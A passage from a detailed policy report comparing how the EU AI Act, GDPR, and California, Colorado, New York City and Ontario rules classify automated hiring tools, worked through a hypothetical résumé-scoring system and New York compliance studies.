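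That case depends on the reviewer doing the work, and employers have a reason to cut review time. At three minutes per application, reviewing 400 takes 20 hours. A recruiter who clears them in two hours, as in the Colorado example, leaves the same record of 400 approvals by a trained person with authority to change the result. Regulators have tried to exclude this kind of review, but the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Unlike Colorado's adopted rules, California's conditions do not mention time, though a reviewer probably could not "analyze" an application in 18 seconds.

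Review time alone would not always show whether a person made the decision. Suppose a reviewer spends the full three minutes and departs from the software in two cases out of 400. The software may be accurate, or the reviewer may be deferring to it without noticing, as researchers have tested in experiments. This reviewer probably meets California's conditions, which concern what the reviewer knows, examines and may change. Under SCHUFA, the same record would count towards treating the software's score as the decision. The SCHUFA test is better at catching deference, but it can also cover an employer whose reviewer reached the same conclusions independently. Asking reviewers to record a view before they see the score would help distinguish deference from independent agreement, but none of the four privacy laws explicitly requires it.

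The employer is also the first to judge whether its own reviewers' involvement was meaningful. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, notes that human review both helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and is a duty under data protection law. An employer that wrongly believes its review was meaningful may therefore also skip the notice, the same problem that Colorado's substantial-factor standard creates.

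The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes California's conditions as an exception that lets companies avoid "burdensome compliance activities". Some of those activities are burdensome, and it is reasonable to spare an employer an opt-out process when a person has considered each application. But a short notice that software scored the application is far less work, and requiring it only when the human review is inadequate removes the easiest way to find out how good the review was.

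## What was the system intended to do? The EU AI Act

Under the privacy laws of the EU, UK, Quebec and California, an employer can generally stay outside the rules on automated decisions by having a competent person make the decision. Human involvement makes almost no difference under the EU AI Act, because the Act classifies a system by the use its provider intends for it. The provider has to settle the classification before the system goes on the market.

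The provider of a high-risk system must meet requirements on accuracy, documentation and human oversight, among other things. The provider of a hiring tool checks its own compliance, because biometric systems are the only listed uses that may need an outside assessor. Employers that use the system also have duties, such as telling applicants about it. These rules apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027.

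The European Commission published the fullest account of which systems are high-risk, its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. The Commission's help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, describes the text as a draft awaiting formal adoption. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them.

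### The order of the questions

A provider has to answer three questions in turn to determine whether a product is high-risk. Is it an AI system? Does its intended purpose include a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas such as education, employment and law enforcement? If so, does Article 6(3) exempt it? A separate test applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The first question probably disposes of the exact-match forklift filter, because the Act's definition of AI, like Ontario's, requires inference.

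When deciding whether a system is a listed use, the European Commission considers only the system's intended purpose. A ranking tool whose users can override every result is as much a listed use as one that rejects people by itself. The Commission reasons that a reviewer cannot change what a system is for. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if providing that oversight took a system out of the category.

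Human involvement can matter at the third question, but only as evidence of what task the system performs. For example, a program that polishes a finished assessment needs a person to have completed the assessment first. The Commission says that adding a requirement for someone to review a system's output does not by itself exempt the system.

### How to establish the intended purpose

The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider cannot limit this purpose with one line in the terms of service. If a vendor's terms exclude recruitment but its website shows a recruiter ranking applicants, the European Commission would still count recruitment as an intended use.

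The draft guidelines are stricter about general-purpose systems. If a provider presents a chatbot as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude hiring, the Commission would deem the chatbot's intended purpose to include high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. This stretches the Act's definition, which refers to uses the provider has *specified*. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for foreseeable uses that fall outside the intended purpose. A court might therefore refuse to infer a purpose just because the provider didn't exclude it. However, a provider that advertises its product for every kind of office work has arguably specified hiring.

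A provider that clearly and consistently excludes hiring can leave its customers with a provider's duties. Under Article 25, a company takes on those duties if it changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that uses such a chatbot to pick the best ten of 400 résumés might be doing this. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, normally requires the original provider to give the new one technical documentation and details of known limitations, but not if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The employer would then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to carry them out. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and until they appear it is unclear whether one recruiter's use of a chatbot is enough to change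 its intended purpose.

### The verbs for hiring, credit and benefits

Annex III uses different verbs for different kinds of decision:

- Recruitment (point 4(a)): recruiting or selecting people, "in particular" placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates
- Managing workers (point 4(b)): making decisions that affect the terms of work, promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks by behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating performance
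- Public benefits (point 5(a)): evaluating eligibility for essential benefits and services, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them
- Credit (point 5(b)): evaluating creditworthiness or establishing a credit score, except to detect financial fraud

The words "in particular" show that the hiring verbs are only examples, so a tool can count as recruitment software without doing any of them. Recruitment also begins before anyone applies, as the European Commission includes sourcing tools, whereas the rules in Ontario and New York protect only applicants. "Selection" covers shortlisting as well as the final choice, a point that Ontario's "select" leaves unclear. It also covers choosing self-employed contractors.

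The Commission reads "analyse and filter" as covering tools that only analyse, although the literal wording requires both, because analysis that affects who reaches the next stage has the same effect as filtering. It would treat converting file formats or sorting degrees into standard categories as mere description.

"Evaluate" covers any assessment of a candidate's suitability, merit or potential, including one expressed in words. The evaluation need not determine who gets the job, but the Commission's draft adds that it should "appreciably" influence the process. That word is not in Annex III, so the draft introduces a vague threshold where the Act had none. For example, a score that makes up 1 per cent of an applicant's mark plainly evaluates the applicant, but its influence might not be appreciable.

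The verbs in the AI Act's credit entry describe what an agency such as SCHUFA does. The Act lists systems intended to establish people's credit scores regardless of how much weight lenders give the scores, although that weight did matter in the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling.

The system must evaluate a natural person, which excludes software that assesses only companies. The Commission also excludes assessing the personal creditworthiness of an owner who backs a company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary of the credit. This is hard to reconcile with Annex III, which refers to evaluating people's creditworthiness and does not mention who benefits. The owner could lose as much from a bad score as any other borrower.

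Annex III's entry on public benefits uses verbs that range from evaluating a claim to taking money back, and it includes private contractors that do this work on an authority's behalf. For managing workers, Annex III uses "make decisions", which, read literally, would leave out software that only advises a manager. The Commission avoids that result by including cases where a person formally decides but relies significantly on the output. It also counts omissions as decisions, such as a failure to promote someone.

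### The four conditions of the Article 6(3) filter

Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", and meets at least one of four conditions. A recital explains that a system does not materially influence the outcome if it has no impact on the substance of a decision, and thereby on its outcome.

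A system can qualify for the exemption if it performs a **narrow procedural task**, such as restructuring, converting or categorising information, or detecting duplicates. The Commission's example is software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for. The software loses the exemption if it also labels documents "useful" or "less useful", or scores or ranks them.

A system improves completed human work only if a person has already reached a result and the system refines it without changing anyone's rights or position. Flagging contradictions in a finished report qualifies, but proposing a substantially different conclusion does not.

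**Detecting patterns or deviations.** Software can compare finished assessments with earlier ones, for instance to find inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. This is the only condition that mentions human review. The software may prompt someone to reconsider an assessment, but that person has to review the original evidence as well as the software's finding.

The system may perform a **preparatory task** for an assessment, such as indexing or searching. In the Commission's example, the system gives a benefits official references to the relevant law and internal guidelines. Giving a specific recommendation on a claim would go beyond preparation.

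The wording does not make clear whether "materially influencing" is a further test. The European Commission rejects any separate assessment of risk, so a system that meets one condition can be exempt even if some risk remains. But it also wants providers to read all four conditions narrowly and in light of the words about material influence. In practice this makes material influence a limit on every condition, so a system that meets the literal words of one could still be classified as high-risk.

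Colorado's law uses nearly the same phrase, but there influence depends on what happened in a particular decision. Under the EU AI Act, the provider must judge influence in advance from what it designed the system to do, so two employers with very different recruiters would get the same classification for the same product.

A provider also cannot split a ranking tool into modules and claim the filter for each one. The Commission assesses linked components together, including those of AI agents, if their combined output materially influences a decision.

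### Profiling closes the filter

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers automated evaluation of things like a person's performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or judgement about them.

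A program that scores applicants for suitability closely fits this definition of profiling. However, the Commission's draft excludes several ranking and scoring tools from the filter because of their material influence, and mentions profiling only for some others, such as background checks. The classification is the same either way, but profiling is the stronger reason, because a provider can more easily dispute how much a score influences recruiters than whether it evaluates applicants.

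A system can be high-risk because it profiles recruiters rather than applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, software looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions and, in doing so, evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Without that profiling, it might be exempt as a tool that detects patterns. A similar audit tool that uses only anonymised data from completed hiring rounds is exempt.

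### The Commission's hiring examples

| What the tool does | Classification in the draft | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants against a job description | High-risk | Its scores are a primary input, even though recruiters can override them |
| Searches profiles for people to invite | High-risk | It filters and identifies candidates |
| Gives applicants a background-check risk score | High-risk | It profiles them |
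| Writes a job description and decides which qualifications to require | High-risk | It can affect who succeeds |
| Writes a job description from qualifications a recruiter set | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Checks professional accreditations against official registers | Exempt | It only confirms a fact, and staff follow up problems |
| Organises information from CVs in a searchable database | Exempt | Clearly defined and limited function |
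| Schedules interviews by availability | Exempt | Purely logistical |
| Flags discriminatory wording in advertisements | Outside Annex III | It does not recruit or select anyone |
| Suggests changes to a candidate's own CV | Outside Annex III | The candidate controls it |

Judging by the accreditation checker, the European Commission would probably exempt AI that looks up forklift licences in an official register and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed" to staff. If the same program rejected every applicant whose licence it could not confirm, an applicant could lose the job because of an error in the register before anyone noticed, and the reason for the exemption would be much weaker.

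Scheduling software is similarly exempt only if it does nothing but schedule, so a program that gave the highest-scoring applicants the earliest interviews would probably not be exempt.

The exemption for the CV database is more doubtful. If the software fails to recognise an applicant's licence, recruiters who search the database for that licence will not find the applicant. The Commission concludes that such a system has no material impact on selection, but this assumes that the software extracts information reliably. The draft also mistakenly cites the provision on preparatory tasks, although it describes the task as narrow and procedural.

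None of these examples is a résumé summariser. Software that displays someone's unaltered employment history may fall outside Annex III, but a competence profile that affects shortlisting is high-risk. A language model that condenses a résumé usually leaves out what it treats as less relevant to the job. That is close to labelling information "less useful", which the Commission does not accept as a narrow procedural task. Most tools that summarise résumés for recruiters would therefore probably remain high-risk. Colorado, by contrast, exempts tools that an individual uses solely to summarise.

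### Who checks the provider's answer

The provider decides whether its own system meets the filter. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons, including why the system does not profile anyone, and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can demand this documentation, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

In 2023, before the Act passed, more than a hundred civil society organisations asked legislators to remove the filter, arguing that it let companies decide for themselves whether the strictest rules applied to them. The registration duty partly addresses that objection, because a public entry shows that a company has claimed the exemption. The Commission encourages organisations buying AI systems to look for these entries.

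In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration duty. The Parliament and member states kept it, and in the amending regulation the European Union called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But under the regulation, the entry no longer includes the provider's summary of why it thinks the system is not high-risk or the list of countries where the system is available. The public can still see which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but must rely on an authority to request the reasoning.

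Companies have the opposite worry. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the filter could be narrower than many providers expect and that it carries obligations of its own. The Commission answers that the filter should be read narrowly because it is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. This is persuasive because the provider benefits from the exemption, while an applicant is harmed by a wrong one.

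The argument is less persuasive for trivial tools. The Commission treats software that sends personalised emails acknowledging job applications as a use listed in Annex III, but one that the filter exempts from high-risk status. On that reading, the provider must document and register a tool that cannot affect anyone's chances. Yet software that checks the wording of job advertisements, which might affect who applies, is outside Annex III and needs no registration. The Commission could fix this by excluding tools that do not affect selection from the recruitment category, without loosening the filter for anything that assesses people.

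### What employers must tell people

The Act uses separate verbs to define two of deployers' duties. Under Article 26(11), a deployer must inform people when it uses a listed high-risk system that makes or *assists* in making decisions about them. The Act doesn't define "assist", but this matters less than in New York because the duty applies only to tools already classified as high-risk. A tool that evaluates candidates will almost always assist a decision about them.

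The duty to inform people is harder to carry out when a system is used before anyone has applied for a job. A sourcing tool may search thousands of profiles to find twenty people, and on a literal reading it has assisted a decision about all of them. Informing everyone it passed over would be impractical. The duty fits targeted advertisements even less well, since the people who most need to know are those who never saw the advertisement. A court might limit the duty to people in a selection process, though Article 26(11) contains no such limit.

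The Article also sets few requirements for the notice's content. A recital adds that the notice should describe the system's purpose and the type of decision, and mention the right to an explanation.

That right, in Article 86, applies when a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

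Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so a rejected applicant can use it even if a recruiter properly considered the application. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it mainly fills the gap that GDPR Article 22 leaves when a person takes part in the decision. It is less certain how much the recruiter must have relied on the system. The accompanying recital describes decisions based "mainly" on the output, but the Article omits that word. The Article's wording should prevail, which would cover a recruiter who weighed a score alongside other evidence. A recruiter who ignored the score has not based the decision on it, but the applicant would have to rely on the employer's word that the score was ignored.

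If a provider claims the filter, neither duty applies, so the provider's self-assessment also determines whether the Act requires applicants to be told about the tool. An employer could still have to notify them under the GDPR.

### The delay to December 2027

The rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and postponed the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Union said the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

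The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing its classification guidelines, according to the newsletter datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The law firm William Fry notes in *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) that the guidance that industry had asked for arrived in the same week as the delay.

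Banks welcomed the extra time, according to Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026). Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the amendments were more cosmetic than real. The EU says it meant to ease compliance without reducing protection. The extra time helps only if the missing standards are published, and progress has been slow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the high-risk standards by October 2026.

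The provision on existing products may matter more to applicants. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market on 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The amending regulation extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model. If a ranking tool first went on sale in November 2027 and its design had not changed significantly, an employer who bought it in 2029 would not have to tell applicants about it under Article 26(11). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but those for private employers have no such deadline. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch before 2 December 2027. However, hiring software changes often, and it is unclear how much a vendor can retrain its model before the design counts as significantly changed.

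The regulation postponed part of the Act but not Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies hiring tools as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. An applicant who asked for an explanation under Article 86 today would probably be too early.

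## Classifying one hiring tool under all of these laws

Under the EU AI Act, the provider classifies a tool before selling it. Under the other laws, the employer does most of the classifying, because the result depends on how the employer uses the tool.

A hypothetical employer receives 400 applications for a warehouse supervisor job. Version 1 of its software is a language model that condenses each résumé into a paragraph. Version 2 adds a score from 0 to 100, from a model trained on past hires. Two employees also rate each résumé out of 100. The score counts for 40 per cent of the total mark and each rating for 30 per cent, and applicants need a total of 68 to get an interview. The employer advertises the same job everywhere these laws apply and is large enough for all of them to cover it.

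To classify the tool, the employer should work through these steps in order:

1. List every output the tool produces.
2. Trace who sees each output, and when.
3. Apply each law's question to those facts.
4. Check the exemptions, most of which depend on the first two steps.
5. Record the reasons for each answer.
6. Write the notice.

### The outputs and who sees them

The best way to list the tool's outputs is to use it as a recruiter does, because sales documents may leave out things that appear on the screen. Version 1 produces a paragraph of text, but it may also put a "strong match" badge beside some names or sort the names. Each is a separate output, and a law may treat the badge differently from the paragraph.

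Version 2 produces a score, a total, and a pass or fail result. If the employer calculates the total in a spreadsheet, Colorado's exclusion for certain spreadsheets, which Proskauer mentions, might apply to that spreadsheet. It would not apply to the software that produced the score.

For each output, the employer should note who sees it, when, and what else that person has read by then. The two employees might rate résumés with or without seeing the score. Under the trivial-impact standard that Colorado considered, a judgment recorded before anyone saw the output counted as evidence that the output had no influence. That evidence would be weak here because the formula adds the score afterwards. California's privacy rules require a reviewer to analyse the output, so an employee who never sees the score cannot be that reviewer. An employer can address both points by having the employees rate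 first and then having a manager, who understands the score and can overturn the total, look at everything together.

If a staffing agency runs the tool, the agency may be the only one that knows these facts. In August the Colorado Department of Law asked the public which party should have the deployer's duties in that case. An employer would be wise to agree with the agency, in their contract, on which of them sends the notices.

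### How a lighter score can still decide the result

Suppose both employees rate an applicant 80. Their ratings contribute 48 points together. The software scores the applicant 45, which contributes 18 points, so the total is 66 and the applicant fails. On the ratings alone, the applicant would have scored 80 and passed.

New York City's second test plainly covers this tool, because the score has more weight than either rating. The employer can avoid that test by changing the weights to 30 per cent for the score and 35 per cent for each rating. The same applicant then gets 13.5 points from the software and 56 from the employees, and passes with 69.5. An applicant with two ratings of 80 now needs a software score of 40 to pass, down from 50, so one with a score of 30 gets 65 and fails. A person whom both employees rated well above the pass mark can therefore still be rejected because of the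 software score, even though it now has the least weight of the three criteria.

New York's third test, on overruling other conclusions, probably does not apply if the employees only enter numbers. One could call two ratings of 80 a conclusion that the applicant is good enough, which the software then overruled. But any score, however lightly weighted, can tip a total that is close to the pass mark. If that counted as overruling, the third test would cover nearly every weighted formula and leave little for the second test to add. The department also removed "or modify" from the third test, and lowering a total is more naturally described as modifying a result than as overruling anyone. If the employees' form also has a box marked "interview" and both tick it, a rejection does overrule a human decision, and the test applies. An employer could therefore affect its coverage by removing the box.

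The 40/30/30 formula also creates a cut-off that the employer may not have noticed. Two perfect ratings are worth 60 points, so an applicant needs at least 8 more from the software, which requires a software score of 20. Anyone who scores below 20 fails, however highly the employees rate them. At 30/35/35, two perfect ratings are worth 70 points, so the software score has no such minimum.

### A cut-off that leaves 250 files unopened

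Now suppose that, to save time, the employer sets the software to reject everyone who scores below 50. That removes 250 applicants, and nobody opens their files. Some of them would have passed under the formula. For example, an applicant with a software score of 45 and two employee ratings of 85 would have had 69 points at the original weights.

The score is now the only factor in rejecting the 250, so New York's first test covers the tool regardless of the weights the employer uses later. An employer that changed the weights to 30/35/35 to avoid the bias audit still needs one.

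Because of the cut-off, some laws also treat applicants in the same hiring round differently. Under Article 22 of the GDPR and California's privacy rules, software alone decided about the 250 applicants, while people took part in the decisions about the other 150. Colorado's test also applies to each decision separately. In Ontario, one line in the job posting covers every applicant, and New York's audit and the EU's high-risk classification apply to the tool as a whole.

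Colorado's Act does not apply to job applicants who live outside the state or to decisions about independent contractors, according to Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law*. Two applicants with the same score for the same job in Denver could therefore have different rights if one lives in Colorado and the other in Wyoming.

When the employer advertises the job, it doesn't know who will score below 50, so it can't use these differences to decide whom to notify in advance. It has to notify everyone who might be affected and apply the differences later, when it owes explanations and reviews.

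### Both versions under each law

In the third column of this table, the employees rate all 400 applicants at 40/30/30. The last column covers only the 250 people below the cut-off.

| Law | Version 1: summaries only | Version 2: score and ratings | Version 2: the 250 unopened files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario's posting rule | Uncertain: a summary that judges suitability assesses the applicant, but one that restates the résumé may not | Applies: scoring is assessing | Applies: the tool also screens |
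| New York City's Local Law 144 | Probably does not apply, but uncertain if the tool adds a "strong match" label, which is a simplified output | Applies: the score outweighs each rating | Applies: the score is the only factor |
| Colorado, trivial-impact standard | Uncertain: exempt if an individual uses it solely to summarise, but describing an applicant as "experienced" may go beyond that | Applies: 40 per cent of the mark is not trivial | Applies: the score settles the outcome |
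| Colorado, substantial-factor standard | Uncertain, for the same reason | Uncertain: depends on whether the ratings support the result and whether anyone can depart from the total | Applies: nobody reviewed anything else |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably does not apply, but uncertain if recruiters nearly always follow a verdict in the summary | Uncertain: people supply most of the mark, but a score below 20 always means rejection | Applies: no person took part |
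| California's privacy rules | Uncertain: a recruiter who reads only the summaries may not have analysed enough | Uncertain: nobody may have analysed the score or have the power to change the total | Applies: no person took part |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Probably high-risk, but uncertain because the draft guidelines have no example of a résumé summariser | High-risk: the tool evaluates and profiles applicants | High-risk, for the same reason |

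Most of the uncertainty about version 1 comes from the wording of the summaries. The employer can reduce it by restricting the software to facts such as employers, dates and licences, although the model still selects which facts to leave out.

Version 2 is hardest to classify under Colorado's substantial-factor standard, which the adopted rules largely follow. Fisher Phillips advised employers to expect coverage under either standard if a tool ranks or scores people. Byte Back thought that, given how companies now work, the substantial-factor standard would make it easier to argue that a tool falls outside the Act. That is probably right for a recruiter who reads the whole application and also happens to see a score. The argument is harder to make for a fixed formula, because one factor in the August draft was whether the decision-maker had authority to decide based on their own review, and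 neither of the two employees can pass an applicant whose total is 66.

If a manager can depart from the total, the employer has a better argument, but only for some applicants. Suppose one applicant has a software score of 45 and two ratings of 50, so the total is 48 and the ratings support the rejection. Another has the same software score but two ratings of 80, which contradict the rejection. The August draft required the employer's evidence to show that the outcome was consistent with the other information. The employer might be able to show this for the first applicant, but probably not for the second. Coverage can therefore differ between two people with the same software score, even if employees read every file.

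The presumption in the adopted rules may not help the 250 applicants below the cut-off, because an employer could argue that nobody reviewed their scores. That argument should still fail, because the score was the only factor in the decision and determined its outcome, which meets the statute's definition without the presumption.

In the EU, Article 22 probably does not apply to most of the people the employees rated. If the SCHUFA ruling extends to hiring, the strongest case for applying it is for people the software scores below 20, because a score that low always leads to rejection.

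### Exemptions and records

Some exemptions depend on size, such as Ontario's for employers with fewer than 25 employees. California's privacy rules apply only to businesses that meet at least one of three thresholds, which Zweifel-Keegan gives as annual revenue above about $28 million, personal information on 100,000 or more consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado has no such threshold, and its Act covers nonprofits. A charity with 30 staff could therefore need a notice for version 2 in Colorado and Ontario but not under California's privacy rules.

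Other exemptions depend on the tool's function. California does not require an employer to offer an opt-out if the employer uses the tool only to assess whether someone can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Version 2 might qualify, but the employer would need evidence that the score predicts job performance. The exception removes only the opt-out requirement, so the employer would still have to give notice. In the EU, version 2 does not qualify for the Article 6(3) filter because it profiles applicants.

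The record should include the date, the software's version number, the weights, the pass mark, the cut-off, and who sees each output. For each law, it should also include the classification, the reason for it, and the fact that would change it. For New York, the entry might read: "The tool is an AEDT because the software rejects everyone who scores below 50 before a person reads the file. Removing the cut-off would not change this if the weights stayed at 40/30/30."

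An employer that relies on human review also needs evidence of that review, such as when each employee opened a résumé and entered a rating. Few recruiting teams have this evidence. Staney, with 20 years in the industry, could not remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they had reached a decision.

### What a notice should tell an applicant

The laws require different notices before the software runs. Ontario requires one line in the job posting. Colorado requires a clear public notice that the employer uses covered ADMT, with instructions for getting more information. California's notice must explain, among other things, what type of output the tool produces and how the employer uses it, whether the output is the sole factor, what role a person plays, and what happens to applicants who opt out. An employer that writes a notice to California's standard will already have most of the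 information that Colorado requires.

Colorado's more detailed disclosure comes after a rejection. The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* has the clearest official examples of how to describe a tool's role. The department revised the rules twice after that draft, so employers should rely on the adopted text for the final wording.

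The draft required the employer to describe the decision, the tool's role in it and the role of any human reviewers, and to give the principal reasons specifically. A statement that a rejection followed from the employer's "internal standards or policies" would not be enough. In one example, the employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that an automated system produced a score, which was "equally weighted along with the scores created by company employees" who did the interviews.

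A bad notice to the applicant with two ratings of 80 and a software score of 45 might read:

> We use technology to support our recruiters. After careful review, our team decided that your application did not meet our internal standards.

The word "support" conceals the fact that the software turned a pass into a fail. The claim about the team is misleading too, because both employees rated the applicant well above the pass mark. The reason given is close to the one that the department singled out as insufficient. A better notice would be:

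> We did not select you for an interview for the warehouse supervisor job. Two employees read your application and each rated it 80 out of 100. An automated system scored it 45 out of 100. The system's score counts for 40 per cent of the total mark and each employee's rating for 30 per cent. Your total was 66 and the pass mark is 68. The system's score was low mainly because your employment history shows less than two years of supervising staff.

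The notice would also have to explain how to get more information about the tool, correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The sentence about the employment history is likely to be the hardest to write. Under the draft, an employer must be able to accurately explain the principal reasons why the tool influenced the decision, so one that bought an unexplained score from a vendor could be in breach even if the score is fair. An employer should find out whether the vendor can supply reasons before using the tool.

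For the 250 people below the cut-off, the notice should state that the automated system was the sole basis for the decision, a phrase the draft used in its housing, lending and insurance examples. It should also give the applicant's score and the cut-off of 50. The draft had a separate rule about disclosing any personal data that led to automatic denial, such as a credit score of 580. It is debatable whether that rule covers a score the tool itself produced, but the employer had to disclose the score anyway.

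In one of the Colorado Department of Law's hiring examples, an employer uses ADMT to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview, relying on information from a consumer reporting agency, which compiles background reports. Federal law already requires the employer to notify the other 77. The employer may add Colorado's required information about the tool and the applicant's rights to that federal notice instead of writing a separate one.

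Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected to a related provision in the October draft that would make employers reveal a tool's final scores to people who request their data. Crenshaw argued that scores often come from proprietary models, and that disclosing them could help someone work out a model's logic and cheat it. That risk is real for fraud detection but weaker in hiring, where an applicant usually sees one score for one application. The applicant also can't correct the score, because the right to correct covers facts such as employment dates and excludes scores and predictions. But without the score and the reasons for it, the applicant would have trouble telling which fact was worth correcting.

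### Common errors

A product's name is a poor guide to which laws cover it. A vendor could sell versions 1 and 2 under the same name and let each customer switch the score on or off. Software without "AI" in its name may still be covered in Colorado, where, according to Littler, the definition includes many kinds of software that employers used long before the recent growth of AI.

Employers also rely too readily on the vendor's description. A vendor may honestly call version 2 "decision support" because it doesn't know that the employer rejects everyone who scores below 50. Even under the EU AI Act, the vendor's classification does not protect an employer that changes the tool's intended purpose.

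Employers that check only the final formula can miss a cut-off. It may be a setting in the software, a filter that a recruiter saved, or an effect of the weights, such as the minimum score of 20 when they are 40/30/30. To find it, employers can ask whether any applicant could have been rejected without a person opening the file, and whether any score would lead to rejection no matter what the ratings are.

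The last error is to classify a tool only once. An update can add a "strong match" badge to version 1, and a retrained model can give lower scores, so that a cut-off of 50 removes 300 applicants instead of 250. Suppliers also switch on new functions unasked. Staney reports that OpenAI turned on its Dots agents by default for its enterprise customers at the start of December 2026. An employer whose recruiters use ChatGPT only to summarise résumés would need to check whether that is still all it does. Under Colorado's August draft, a rejected applicant could ask for the tool's version number, so the employer should be able to match that number to a classification in its records.

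## How employers and human reviewers behave under these definitions

An employer that classifies its tool, as in the warehouse example, normally doesn't disclose the result. New York City's Local Law 144 is a partial exception, because an employer that accepts that its tool is an AEDT must publish a summary of its audit. Researchers can therefore count these employers, but they can't tell why the others have published nothing.

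### What students found in New York

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits in the autumn of 2023, a few months after the law took effect. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from leading internship providers and companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, after excluding those far from New York. The students, acting as job seekers, spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the results and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

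The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among the 391 employers. The figures were similar for the 267 employers that had vacancies in the city at the time, at 14 audits and 12 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send to applicants afterwards. The sample also leans towards employers of graduates, so the result may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

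It is tempting to conclude that 95 per cent of these employers broke the law, but the data don't support that. An employer without an AEDT has nothing to publish, and the employer itself decides whether it has one. The researchers call the result "null compliance": an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was never subject to it. They list seven possible reasons for the silence, which have different legal consequences:

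| Why an outsider finds nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no AEDT | No |
| It uses an AEDT but is unaware of the law | Yes |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it | Yes |
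| It sends notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice goes |
| It has put the documents where few people would look | Possibly, because the summary must be easy to find |

The wording of the definition matters most when an employer has decided that the law does not cover its tool, which may be common. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. This group is small and self-selected, and an employer could give that answer either because it has no hiring software or because it uses a score but gives it less weight than an interview.

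Some of the employers that published no audit were probably covered. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 Resume Builder survey in which 21 per cent of companies rejected applicants without human review. If the same share held among the 267 employers with jobs in New York, about 56 were rejecting people by software alone. Only 14 of the 267 had published an audit. The comparison is loose, because the survey covered different companies and some of them may have used fixed rules, such as the forklift filter, that are probably not AEDTs.

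The audits that employers published had suspiciously good results. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the level at which US regulators generally start to suspect discrimination. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many hiring tools, perhaps most, have ratios below that level. Several of them had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began searching.

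Employers have a financial reason to decide that their tools are not AEDTs. Publishing a poor ratio gives evidence to anyone who might sue, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more than the maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. An employer that decides its tool is not an AEDT publishes nothing and may never have to defend that decision.

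### Later counts and the state's audit of the regulator

The number of audits people find depends heavily on how hard they look. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, reported five companies with published results in the September after the law took effect, but the Cornell researchers had already found reports from 14 employers by early August. In the most thorough search, described in *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits.

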